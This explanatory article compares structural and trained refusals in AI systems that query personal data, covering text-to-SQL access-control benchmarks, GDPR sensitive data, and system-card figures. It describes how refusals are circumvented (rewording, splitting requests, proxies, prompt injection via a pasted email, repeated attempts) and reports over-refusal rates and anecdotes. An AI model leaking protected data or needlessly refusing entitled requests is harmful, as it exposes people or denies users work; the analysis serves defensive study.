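# Structural and trained refusals in AI systems that query sensitive personal data

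## Where a system that queries personal data can refuse

Hospitals, banks and police forces keep records about people in databases. Until recently, anyone who wanted information from them had to know SQL, the standard database query language, or ask a colleague who did. With a text-to-SQL system, a user types a question in plain language, a language model translates it into SQL, the database runs the query, and the model usually turns the result back into a sentence. Some products use a search form or a fixed set of query tools instead of free-form SQL, but the steps are much the same.

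Most organisations limit what each database user can see through role-based access control, which gives each job role permission for certain tables, columns and operations. Conventional software applies these rules identically every time, but a language model generates text from learned patterns. As Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, it could therefore answer the same question differently depending on the phrasing or context.

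Sensitive attributes are facts about a person that law or policy protects, such as health, race, religion or immigration status. Two broad kinds of refusal can keep a system that queries personal data away from them. The model can decline, either because training gave it a tendency to do so (a trained refusal) or because a rule in its prompt requires it to (an instructed refusal). Alternatively, ordinary software, permissions or missing data can block the request whatever the model produces (a structural refusal).

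### A clinic table and one request

Take an invented clinic that keeps a single table, `visits`:

| name | postcode | age | clinician | visit_date | diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | 1040 | 34 | Dr Osei | 3 March | HIV |
| Jonas Adler | 1040 | 71 | Dr Brandt | 3 March | hypertension |
| Ruth Simon | 1070 | 52 | Dr Brandt | 5 March | depression |
| Peter Novak | 1070 | 34 | Dr Osei | 9 March | HIV |
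| Lena Hart | 1090 | 52 | Dr Brandt | 12 March | asthma |

Dr Osei runs the HIV service and sees no other patients. Dr Brandt is a general practitioner. A billing clerk sends the invoices, and the clinic lets her read every column except `diagnosis`.

The clerk types: "What illness does Maria Keller have?" The model receives her question together with the schema, which is the list of the database's tables and columns, and writes:

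`SELECT diagnosis FROM visits WHERE name = 'Maria Keller';`

The database runs the query and returns one value. The model writes "Maria Keller has HIV", and the clerk reads a diagnosis she had no right to see. The query translates her question correctly, and most text-to-SQL benchmarks would score it as a success because they assume that every user has unrestricted access. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fill this gap.

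### Eight places to stop it

Refusal can be built in as early as training, when developers show the model requests paired with the refusals they want. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits such a refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that names the concern, such as illegality or physical harm. This general safety training doesn't include a particular clinic's staff list. Klisura and colleagues therefore also tried more specific training, in which each example contains a question, a schema, the user's role and permissions, and the correct outcome.

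The next place is the prompt, where the clinic can state that the user is a billing clerk and may not see diagnoses. Klisura and colleagues tested a version with instructions for the model to work out which tables and columns the question needs, compare them with the user's permissions, and output either the SQL or "Access Denied". The clinic could also add a guard model, a separate model that reads the clerk's question and either blocks it or passes it to the main model.

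The system can also limit what the main model can write. The mild form shows the model only the part of the schema that the clerk may use. This changes the prompt but not the database, so a model that guesses the column name `diagnosis` can still write it. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) describe a much stricter limit in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*. A language model writes a query one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing among scored candidates. Wherever the query needs a column name, their program sets the score of every forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model cannot pick it.

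Once the query exists, a program can parse it, list the columns it uses and compare them with the columns the clerk's role allows. The program has to check more than the output columns. The query `SELECT name FROM visits WHERE diagnosis = 'HIV';` returns only names, which the clerk may see, but it reveals two diagnoses. The parser that Fei and colleagues use therefore also collects columns from filter conditions, joins, groupings and sort orders.

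The database itself can also refuse. If the account running the query has no permission to read the `diagnosis` column, the database returns an error or, in some products, silently masks the values. Row-level security limits access by row, so a clinician's account might reach only her own patients' records. Fei and colleagues want this layer to stay deterministic, but they reasonably object to relying on it alone, because the clerk gets a failed query with no explanation and somebody has to sort it out by hand.

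The clinic could also give the billing system a copy of the table without the diagnosis column. After the model replies, a filter can remove anything that looks like the name of a disease. This filter is easy to get past, because the clerk can ask whether Maria Keller has the same illness as Peter Novak, and the reply "Yes" contains no disease name to remove.

### Where a refusal sits and what it reads

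How late a control acts is only a partial guide to how safe it is, because even adjacent controls can read quite different inputs.

| Place | What it reads | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the user's words | the model's judgement |
| Rule in the prompt | the user's words and the stated role | the model's judgement |
| Guard model on the request | the user's words | a second model's judgement |
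| Limit on what the model can write | the query as it forms | software |
| Check of the finished query | the query | software, or a model acting as verifier |
| Database permissions | the query and the account | software |
| Data never supplied | nothing | the column's absence |
| Filter on the answer | the reply | software or a model |

The guard model and the constrained decoder of Miyamoto and colleagues both act before a finished query exists. The guard model classifies the clerk's sentence, so rewording the sentence can change the verdict. The decoder restricts what the main model can build, and it masks the same columns however the clerk phrases the question. Ordinary software can also check the wording of a question before a query is built. A filter that rejects any question containing "diagnosis" is as deterministic as a database permission, but it lets through "What illness does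 Maria Keller have?" Police camera searches have word filters at this stage, and users get round them. Conversely, the verifier that Klisura and colleagues tested checks the finished query, which is the right thing to check, but the verifier is a language model and can misjudge the query.

A control also needs the power to stop an action. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of agents whose permissions can change while they work, compares an advisory check with a hard gate in separate runs of a Qwen model. The advisory check lets every proposed action go ahead, while the gate allows only authorised ones. The model made eight unauthorised attempts in 128 episodes under each control. All eight went ahead under the advisory check and none did under the gate, a result the definitions all but guarantee. The equal number of attempts is more informative, because it shows that the gate blocked unauthorised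 actions without improving the model's judgement.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) calls where authorisation happens the most consequential design choice for agents that query company data. If the model that writes the query also decides what the user may see, any edit to the prompt could expose restricted data, even an edit made for unrelated reasons. The paper also warns about requests that are only partly allowed. If a clerk asks for names, dates and diagnoses and the system drops the diagnoses without saying so, she gets a plausible answer to a question she did not ask. It is better for the system to reject the request, explain what is missing, or ask her to narrow it.

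### Same query, same decision

The main argument for structural refusal is that two wordings that yield the same query get the same decision, as long as the decision depends only on the user's role and the columns the query touches.

In the notation of Fei and colleagues, let Perm(Y) be the set of all (table, column, operation) triples that a query Y uses, and let Π_r be the set of triples that role r may use. The system allows Y if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π_r and denies it otherwise. The rule does not refer to the user's question. "What illness does Maria Keller have?" and "My supervisor urgently needs to know what's wrong with Keller" both lead to a query that uses (visits, diagnosis, SELECT), a triple the clerk's role lacks, so the system denies both. No wording can get a clerk's query that uses `diagnosis` past the check.

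The wording of a request can affect whether the system refuses it, but only by changing the query the model writes. Suppose a clerk may see the dates of visits but not every column in the visit records. If she asks for "Maria Keller's visits", the model may well write `SELECT *`, which requests every column, and the check will deny it. If she asks for the dates of the visits, she will get them. Fei and colleagues allow for this case, in which the user is entitled to an answer but the model's query includes a column it doesn't need.

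A model that decides whether to refuse based on a request's wording may not make the same decision when the request is rephrased, and there is evidence of this inconsistency in practice. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses "semantic confusion" to mean contradictory refusal decisions across paraphrases with the same meaning, and finds that an overall refusal rate can hide the problem. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), requests for a list of doctors or nursing homes were never refused, while requests framed around advice or trust were refused 64 to 84% of the time. Those users wanted recommendations rather than anyone's records, and asking for advice is arguably a different request from asking for a list. The figures therefore show that framing can greatly affect refusals, but they are little guide to how often a clinic's assistant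 would be inconsistent.

A control that refuses inconsistently can leak, by letting through a protected value or a query that would return one, and it can also over-refuse, by declining a request the user was entitled to make. Users who explain themselves do not necessarily get fewer over-refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on criminal-law requests and found that they refused more often when the prompt stated the user's legal authority. The wording of that statement affected some models much more than others. On 200 prompts from the category most prone to refusal, paraphrasing the lawyer's introduction raised one model's refusals from 34 to 57 and changed another's by only one.

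Published leak rates can be misleading. Fei and colleagues count a violation when the model writes a query outside the role's permissions, and Miyamoto and colleagues define their leakage rate similarly. Database permissions could still block that query, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone saw the data. Fei and colleagues also divide both violations and over-refusals by the total number of test cases, so both rates depend on the share of cases that call for a refusal. On one of their three benchmarks that share is 76%, so a useless system that refused everything would score a violation rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of only 24%.

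### Other words, parts and proxies

Rewording means asking for the same information differently, and the clerk has several ways to do it.

A user can reword a question to avoid medical terms. A guard model may pass "What's behind Keller's March invoice?", for example. To answer it, though, the main model still has to write a query that reads `diagnosis`, and a check on columns denies that query however the question is worded.

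The clerk can also ask for a diagnosis in parts. "Does Keller's diagnosis start with H?" reveals less than the full value, but a few such questions reveal all of it. The column rule still blocks these questions, because each one uses the forbidden column. That protection fails if the clinic relaxes the rule, for example by letting her see patient counts by diagnosis for a monthly report. She then asks how many 34-year-olds in postcode 1040 have HIV, and the answer is one. She asks for the names of all 34-year-olds in that postcode, and the only name is Maria Keller's. Both queries comply with the relaxed rule, and only their combination reveals that Keller has HIV. The guarantee that Miyamoto and colleagues give for their decoder covers only single queries for the same reason.

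The clerk can also use a proxy, a permitted attribute that reveals the sensitive one. "Which doctor did Maria Keller see?" yields a query on `name` and `clinician`, which the column rule allows because she needs both for her invoices. The answer is Dr Osei, and everyone at the clinic knows what Dr Osei treats. Fei and colleagues exclude this kind of inference from their benchmark. Their example is a user who may not see salaries but works them out from hourly wages and hours worked. A model's judgement could help here. If the clerk asks for "everyone who saw the HIV doctor", a model could recognise from her wording what she is after, which a program that reads only column names could not do. But the model would also have to allow the invoice run, which lists every patient with their clinician.

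How much this matters depends on who is rewording the request. An honest clerk may reword one by accident, with no plan to learn anyone's diagnosis. Klisura and colleagues worry about such employees, who may cross a role boundary without meaning to. A persistent user, however, will keep rewording until a request succeeds. Suppose a refusal based on judgement fails for 2 wordings in 100, and the failures are independent. The probability that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failed ones and near-identical wordings tend to get the same result, but even a small failure rate gives little protection against someone with time to make many attempts. Rewording does not improve the user's chance of getting past the column rule.

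Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction, and it can happen without any ill will from the user. For example, a clerk might paste in an email from a patient's relative that contains a line telling the assistant to add the diagnosis to its reply. A refusal that depends on the model's judgement can fail if the model follows that line. A database permission still blocks the query, because the clerk's account cannot read diagnoses. If a clinician pasted in the same email, the query would go through, because her account can read them. Structural controls therefore limit injected text to the data that the user's role can access, which for some roles is a great deal.

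### What EU law counts as sensitive

The clinic chose to protect one column, while EU data protection law protects a different set of data. Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, subject to exceptions such as explicit consent. These categories, which do not include immigration status, cover data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation.

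Data that reveal such a fact indirectly can count too. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* reviews a 2022 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a partner's name can fall under Article 9 because it can disclose sexual orientation. The Court restated the test in July 2026, in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* on Austrian athletes whose doping bans had appeared online. It held that it is enough that the data can reveal a person's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". In principle, a published ban does not reveal anything about health, and even the name of the banned substance is generally not enough on its own. The name may be enough when combined with other information, for example where an athlete took the substance for a particular medical condition and never applied for an exemption.

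The EU is reforming the GDPR, but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not change the definition of special-category data, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training, and that talks with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has its own position.

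The GDPR counts data about the provision of health care services as health data if it reveals something about a patient's health. Maria Keller's appointment with Dr Osei plainly qualifies, and her name and visit date very probably do too, since they show that she sought treatment. The clerk therefore handles special-category data with every invoice, and the clinic needs an Article 9 exception to let her do so. A database permission can enforce the rule about the `diagnosis` column exactly, but it cannot apply the Court's test, which depends on what a reader could work out from the rest of Keller's row and from whatever else that reader knows.

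## Chat assistants asked about named people

General chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have no separate field for sensitive data that software can lock, like the `diagnosis` column in a clinic's billing system. When a user asks about a named person, the assistant draws on what it retained from training, any photograph the user uploads and, in many products, a live web search. A person's home address may appear on the same web page as their job title. Developers have therefore relied mostly on training the model to decline.

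### How developers train a refusal

A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. If an address usually follows a request for one in the training text, the model will also tend to answer such requests with an address, real or made up.

Developers then train the model on example answers. OpenAI wanted GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepted images, to decline questions about people that cannot be answered from a picture. One example in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) pairs a photo of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with the desired reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Testers who were trying to make the model misbehave supplied such cases, and human reviewers checked them. Training on the pairs adjusts the model's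 weights (its internal numerical settings) to make the desired reply more probable.

The next stage uses preference ratings, in which raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers typically use many such choices to fit a second model that gives each reply a score r. They assume that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores 2 points higher than B, about 88% of raters should choose A. Further training then makes the main model more likely to give replies that score well. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a reply that gives a stranger's home address, refusals become more likely in similar situations. If they also mark down needless refusals, the model learns something about when to answer.

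The last component is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the product's operator places before every conversation. It does not change the model's weights and works only because the model has learned to follow such instructions, so a refusal that depends on it is an instructed refusal.

These steps give the model a probability of refusing that depends on all the text in its context, rather than a stored rule such as "never reveal an address". Training raises that probability for the wordings in the examples and, if it generalises well, for others with the same meaning. It may have less effect on unusual wordings. Even an identical request can be refused one time and answered the next, because most products choose each token partly at random.

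To make GPT-4V refuse illicit requests in more forms, OpenAI took text examples, replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures and varied the system messages around them. In internal tests afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and all requests for unfounded conclusions about people. Only half of its refusals to draw such conclusions had the short form OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5%.

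### Who is in this photograph?

OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people, whether a user uploaded a photo and asked who it showed or uploaded two and asked whether they showed the same person. The model was supposed to decline most questions about age and race too. These were ordinary questions. In a sample of prompts from early users, a fifth asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including questions such as "who is this?"

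OpenAI measured the refusals using public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees to stand in for private and semi-private people. It reported that in these internal evaluations it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of the time and to identify nobody correctly. The company still described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

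The 98% covers two different groups. GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because its training data contained many pictures of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. It could not recognise people with few pictures online. Missing data was therefore the main protection for most private individuals, and the trained refusal mattered mainly for public figures. That would change if a developer gave the assistant a face-search service like PimEyes or Clearview AI, because the model could then name people without remembering their faces.

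### What blurring faces cost blind users

OpenAI also tried a structural step, which affected blind people most. The app Be My Eyes gives blind and low-vision users descriptions of what their phone camera captures. In 2023 it began testing Be My AI, in which GPT-4V wrote the descriptions. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

The Decoder, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that OpenAI masked faces and did not let GPT-4 process them. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), a notice from Be My Eyes to its users, also attributes the change to OpenAI's engine, which "may blur faces or omit facial descriptions". Where the masking applied, the model received a picture with no usable face. The notice does not specify how many descriptions were missing because of masking and how many because the model declined to describe what it could see.

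Masking faces is a strong way to prevent face recognition because rewording the question cannot bring back the face. Masking leaves other clues, such as a name badge or a caption, so a model can sometimes still work out who is in a photo.

Without descriptions of faces, blind people found it difficult to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. One tester had told Be My Eyes how much it meant to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. Be My Eyes stressed that its users were asking for basic descriptions of faces, and that identification was a separate matter with harder legal problems. It also warned that the app might fail or refuse to describe some pictures of people while the company worked on a solution.

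Blurring had this drawback because it alters the picture whatever the user asks. "Does my daughter look happy here?" and "Who is this woman?" both require a visible face. To answer the first and decline the second, a system has to interpret the request, which means relying on the model's judgement again. OpenAI took roughly that approach. A week after the notice, it said it was designing ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted people do, and it left open whether they should get special consideration.

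### Private details and the 2026 figures

Requests for contact details produce needless refusals as well as leaks. In an exchange of posts in June 2026, a poster complained that Claude had refused to supply a researcher's email address, though the researcher had published it. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, recalled that Microsoft's Copilot had once refused him a similar request and then answered when he gave it a list of names. We can't tell from two anecdotes, one of them a recollection, how often this happens. But Copilot's responses, as Dietterich described them, were clearly inconsistent, because if a single address is too private to give out, a list of them should be too. A database permission on an `email` column would have treated both requests alike.

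Recent system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, contain little that measures this directly. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, and its main table of text tests has eight categories, none about personal data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has no section on identifying people either. These documents therefore provide no updated figure to compare with the 98% from 2023, and their nearest evidence is about harmful requests in general.

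Anthropic tested its models on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each test with no system prompt, as an outside developer might use the model, and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai |
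|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. It also raised needless refusals from zero to roughly one in 300 benign requests. At least in these tests, the prompt prevented most of the harmful replies that remained after training. Developers who build on the model without this prompt have to supply their own instructions.

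The models in the table don't improve steadily, since Fable 5.1 did worse without a system prompt than its predecessor, Fable 5. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic graded these strictly, and a reply that discouraged drug use could still count as harmful if it included procedural detail. The 5.33% figure is therefore not the rate at which Claude gives away private details. Anthropic has since released a successor, presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

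Two other results from the 5.1 tests are more relevant to requests about named people. In longer conversations about tracking and surveillance, the model without a system prompt behaved appropriately less often than Mythos 5. A separate audit found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and someone who wants an ex-partner's address has an obvious reason to make such a claim.

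### Rewording the request

Testers have long found that refusals depend on surface features of a request. OpenAI reported that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but could fail to refuse when the names or symbols were less familiar. Rewording a request can also lead to more refusals, as it did with the criminal-law prompts.

Newer models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Anthropic's reviewers judged Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. They also noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. Anthropic said these patterns were not pervasive.

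Conversations are a harder test than single requests because the user can change approach after each reply. Anthropic has a second Claude model play the user, using a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations. Part of that gap may come from the two tests' different grading rules. With the claude.ai system prompt, the figures were 99.98% for single requests and 100% for conversations.

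Splitting a request into parts is harder to defend against because each part may be acceptable on its own. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic, in ten of them the testers had divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal. Only four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, and in each of those a second, weaker model supplied critical steps. These results concern software attacks, but someone could also work out a person's daily movements from several answers that each look harmless.

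Automated attackers now extract much less than these ten cases might suggest. Gray Swan, a security company, ran one against Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity questions. Answers to dual-use questions have both legitimate and harmful applications. The attacker extracted useful information for only two questions, both dual-use. Besides its own refusals, Fable 5.1 had extra safeguards in that test, which Anthropic built for cybersecurity and biology. A question about someone's home address might not trigger any equivalent safeguard.

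### Trying again and again

The fifty attempts in the clinic example are one case of a general formula. If each attempt gets past the refusal with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% if p is 5% and 18% if p is 1%. An even chance of success takes ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) attempts, which is about 14 if p is 5% and 69 if p is 1%.

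Small gains in a high success rate therefore matter more than they seem. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the average share of prompt injection attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attacks were independent, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of success before the improvement and about 330 after it.

Because real attempts are not independent, the formula can err in either direction. Two assistants could each answer 5% of forbidden requests but respond differently to repetition. If the first gives every request a fresh 5% chance on each attempt, 20 attempts will succeed at least once 64% of the time. If the second always answers the same 5% of requests and no others, the figure stays at 5% however often each request is repeated. Most models probably fall somewhere between the two. For a given average, the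 more the chance of success varies between requests, the more the formula overstates the effect of repetition. Anthropic's 5.33% therefore cannot simply be used as p, because it is an average over many different prompts and does not show how often a refused prompt would succeed on a second try.

However, a user who reads each refusal can adjust the next attempt to improve the chance of success. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each try, at least one of 20 tries succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 18% if it stays at 1%. The formula also doesn't account for whether the user stays in one conversation, where earlier refusals remain in view, or starts a new one without them.

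Measuring the results of repeated attempts is better than calculating them. In its tests of longer conversations, OpenAI gives automated attackers a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. The attackers adapt to the model's replies, and OpenAI did not use them in the model's training. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. In its August report on GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI acknowledged difficulties with the measure. With a large budget, one misjudgement by the grading software can change the result, and OpenAI called its figures "directional rather than definitive".

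Developers can also respond to users who keep trying. OpenAI trained Astra to allow more conservative refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk. Another safeguard, which the company tested on conversations about self-harm and violence, combines warning signs from separate conversations. Both make starting a new conversation less useful for getting around refusals, but they risk more refusals for users flagged by mistake.

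### When there is no column to lock

The case for trained refusal is strongest for assistants that search the open web, because they have no predefined list of what each user may see. A hospital can decide in advance which staff may read diagnoses, and even a text-to-SQL model can be given a list of tables and permissions. Web pages often mix public and private details, so the page that gives a surgeon's office number may also name her children.

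Context also matters. A patient who wants to send a surgeon a question has a good reason to ask for her work email address. A former partner who has just described following her home should not get even the name of her gym. A program that blocked every email address would refuse to give either person hers. It would also have refused to give the researcher's published address every time, which is consistent but unhelpful. A model can at least consider the rest of the conversation, but this argument is weakened by the fact that the user supplies most of the context and can leave out the stalking.

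Some structural options remain, and they work best where a developer can do without a capability altogether. If nobody should be able to identify strangers from photographs, the developer can leave out the face-matching tool, and the assistant can still describe a picture. This preserves far more useful information than blurring faces, which also hides a relative's expression. The model may still recognise celebrities from its training data, so a trained refusal is still useful.

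Developers can also reduce the amount of personal information in a model's training data, as OpenAI does by filtering. A model cannot reproduce from memory a detail that was not in its training data, whatever the user asks, but filtering on this scale is bound to miss some details. A web search can also find details that were filtered out, so the developer could bar the search tool from sites that sell home addresses and phone numbers. The block would work however a request was worded, but it would not cover an address on a local club's web page.

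A limit on attempts reduces n without changing p. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, and again assuming independence, a lock after three refused requests for the same person's details would reduce the overall chance of success from 64% over 20 attempts to 14%. Ordinary software can count the refusals, but recognising that three differently worded questions concern the same person and the same kind of fact would probably require another model. A user could also get three more attempts by opening a second account.

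## Text-to-SQL models told who may see what

A clinic can give a text-to-SQL model an exact list of the columns each user may read, which a chat assistant searching the web lacks. The model then only has to compare the columns a question needs with that list, which looks much easier than judging whether a surgeon's email address is private. But the refusal still depends on the model's judgement, and three studies measured how reliable that judgement is. Two of them, by Fei and colleagues and by Klisura and colleagues, tested whether models refuse users who lack permission, and the third, *Text-to-Refused-SQL* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models refuse users who have it.

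### Adding users to a benchmark

A text-to-SQL benchmark normally consists of databases, questions and a reference query for each question. Fei and colleagues added users with different permissions to three such benchmarks. Spider has small databases from many fields, BIRD has larger and messier ones from professional settings, and LiveSQLBench imitates company workloads and includes requests that change data. For each database, a language model inferred what kind of organisation might use it, proposed job roles, and gave each role permission for certain columns and operations. Software rejected sets of roles that were nearly identical or that allowed or denied almost everything. Three of four human reviewers then had to approve each set. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed at the first attempt, 16 passed after the model tried again, and the reviewers corrected nine by hand. Pairing every question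 with every role for its database produced 21,502 test cases.

A program labels each case by checking the reference query against the role's permissions. This makes the labels consistent, but each label depends on a single way of answering the question. If the reference query fails the check, the program labels the case as a refusal, even when a different query could answer the question from permitted columns alone.

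Klisura and colleagues built a similar test with simpler roles. They defined four roles for each of 153 Spider databases and 80 BIRD databases. The first can read everything, the second only some tables, the third every table but only some columns, and the fourth very little. This produced about 55,000 cases, which a program labelled in the same way.

Fei and colleagues sort every response into one of six outcomes. The clinic's billing clerk, who may see visit dates but not diagnoses, can illustrate them.

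| Outcome | The clerk asks for | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Keller's visit dates | a permitted query that returns the dates |
| Wrong | Keller's visit dates | a permitted query that returns something else |
| Over-refusal | Keller's visit dates | a refusal |
| Proper refusal | Keller's diagnosis | a refusal |
| Violation correct | Keller's diagnosis | a query that returns the diagnosis |
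| Violation wrong | Keller's diagnosis | a query that returns something else |

A query for the visit dates also counts as a violation if it needlessly reads the `diagnosis` column. The last outcome in the table covers two different failures. The model might leak another patient's diagnosis, or it might return Keller's postcode when it should have refused, which exposes nothing because the clerk is allowed to see the postcode.

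### What the rules in the prompt achieved

Fei and colleagues gave thirteen models the schema, a role's permissions and a question in a single prompt, without worked examples. They paired each question with one randomly chosen role, ran the test five times and averaged the results. The table gives violations as a percentage of all cases, with over-refusals in brackets.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
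|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 (2.0) | 10.5 (0.7) | 17.8 (4.5) |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6 (1.7) | 12.7 (0.7) | 19.7 (4.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 (3.0) | 7.7 (1.8) | 13.3 (8.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 (2.1) | 21.2 (0.9) | 35.3 (3.8) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 (10.4) | 29.7 (5.1) | 25.4 (12.2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 (2.4) | 8.8 (1.4) | 26.8 (6.1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, "Coder" | 33.6 (0.6) | 49.9 (0.1) | 45.2 (2.8) |
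| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7 (0.1) | 65.1 (0.1) | 82.0 (0.3) |

Error rates measured against all cases make the better models look more reliable than they were, because only 47% of cases on Spider, 65% on BIRD and 76% on LiveSQLBench called for a refusal. If all of GPT-5's violations fell among those cases, it failed in roughly 6%, 16% and 23% of them. Over-refusal rates are understated for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 over-refused in 8.6% of all LiveSQLBench cases, which is more than a third of the requests its users were entitled to make.

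Several of the smaller models practically ignored the permissions. Snowflake's model specialises in SQL and writes good queries, but its violation rates are about the same as those of a model that never refuses anyone. High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark therefore doesn't indicate that a model will follow access rules.

Fei and colleagues argue that training a model to reason about SQL weakens its refusals. They cite Snowflake's model, which wrote better queries than the Qwen model it is based on but was no better at refusing. But in their DeepSeek results, the reasoning variant broke the rules in 2.1% of Spider cases, compared with 33.6% for the "Coder" variant. Reasoning seems to help if the model uses it to check the permissions, and training a model only to produce working SQL may not teach it to do so.

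The other study that tested prompting supports this reading. Klisura and colleagues score refusals with F1, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the model's refusals that were right, recall R is the share of forbidden requests that it refused, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a model cannot do well by refusing everyone or by refusing only the most obvious cases. With a single prompt and no worked examples, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.708 on Spider, for an F1 of 0.797. About 9% of its refusals were mistaken, and it answered 29% of the requests it should have refused. Worked examples raised its F1 to 0.832. When the researchers then removed the instruction to reason step by step, F1 fell to 0.743.

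However, worked examples don't reliably help. On LiveSQLBench, Fei and colleagues added two, four or six examples to the prompt, half of which showed refusals. The combined score for access decisions improved for one Gemma model, hardly changed for GPT-5-mini and fell by nearly six points for DeepSeek's Coder variant.

All of these figures describe older models. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also has successors. Klisura and colleagues tested still weaker models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. The violation rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. The comparisons between methods are more likely to hold, but the results for hidden schemas show that these can also change as models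 improve.

### Do harder questions cause more violations?

Many database questions require a join, which combines two tables by matching a column they share. An otherwise harmless question can be forbidden because answering it requires a join. In one example from Fei and colleagues, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. She may read the sales table, but the query has to match it to the employee table through staff identifiers and then read each person's department. Her role doesn't have access to the identifiers or the departments. She doesn't mention identifiers in her question, so the model can detect the problem only by planning the query first.

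Averaged over all the models, violations rose with the number of joins and with question difficulty. On BIRD, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the hardest, and Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 50.7% to 70.8%. Fei and colleagues take this to mean that models under heavier load put answering the question ahead of the access rules.

Much of the rise has a simpler explanation. Harder questions use more columns, so the role is more likely to lack access to at least one of them, and a larger share of the questions calls for a refusal. Gemma 3 4B almost never refused at any level of difficulty, yet its violation rate on BIRD rose from 62% to 82%. Those two figures are close to the share of questions that called for a refusal at each level. If we take them as that share, GPT-5's failure rate on such questions barely changed, from about 15% on simple questions to 16% on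 the hardest.

On Spider, part of the effect remains after the same correction. Among cases that called for a refusal, GPT-5 failed on about 4% of easy questions and 7% of the hardest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 9% and 33%. Complexity seems to make some models fail more often, but the published violation rates overstate the increase.

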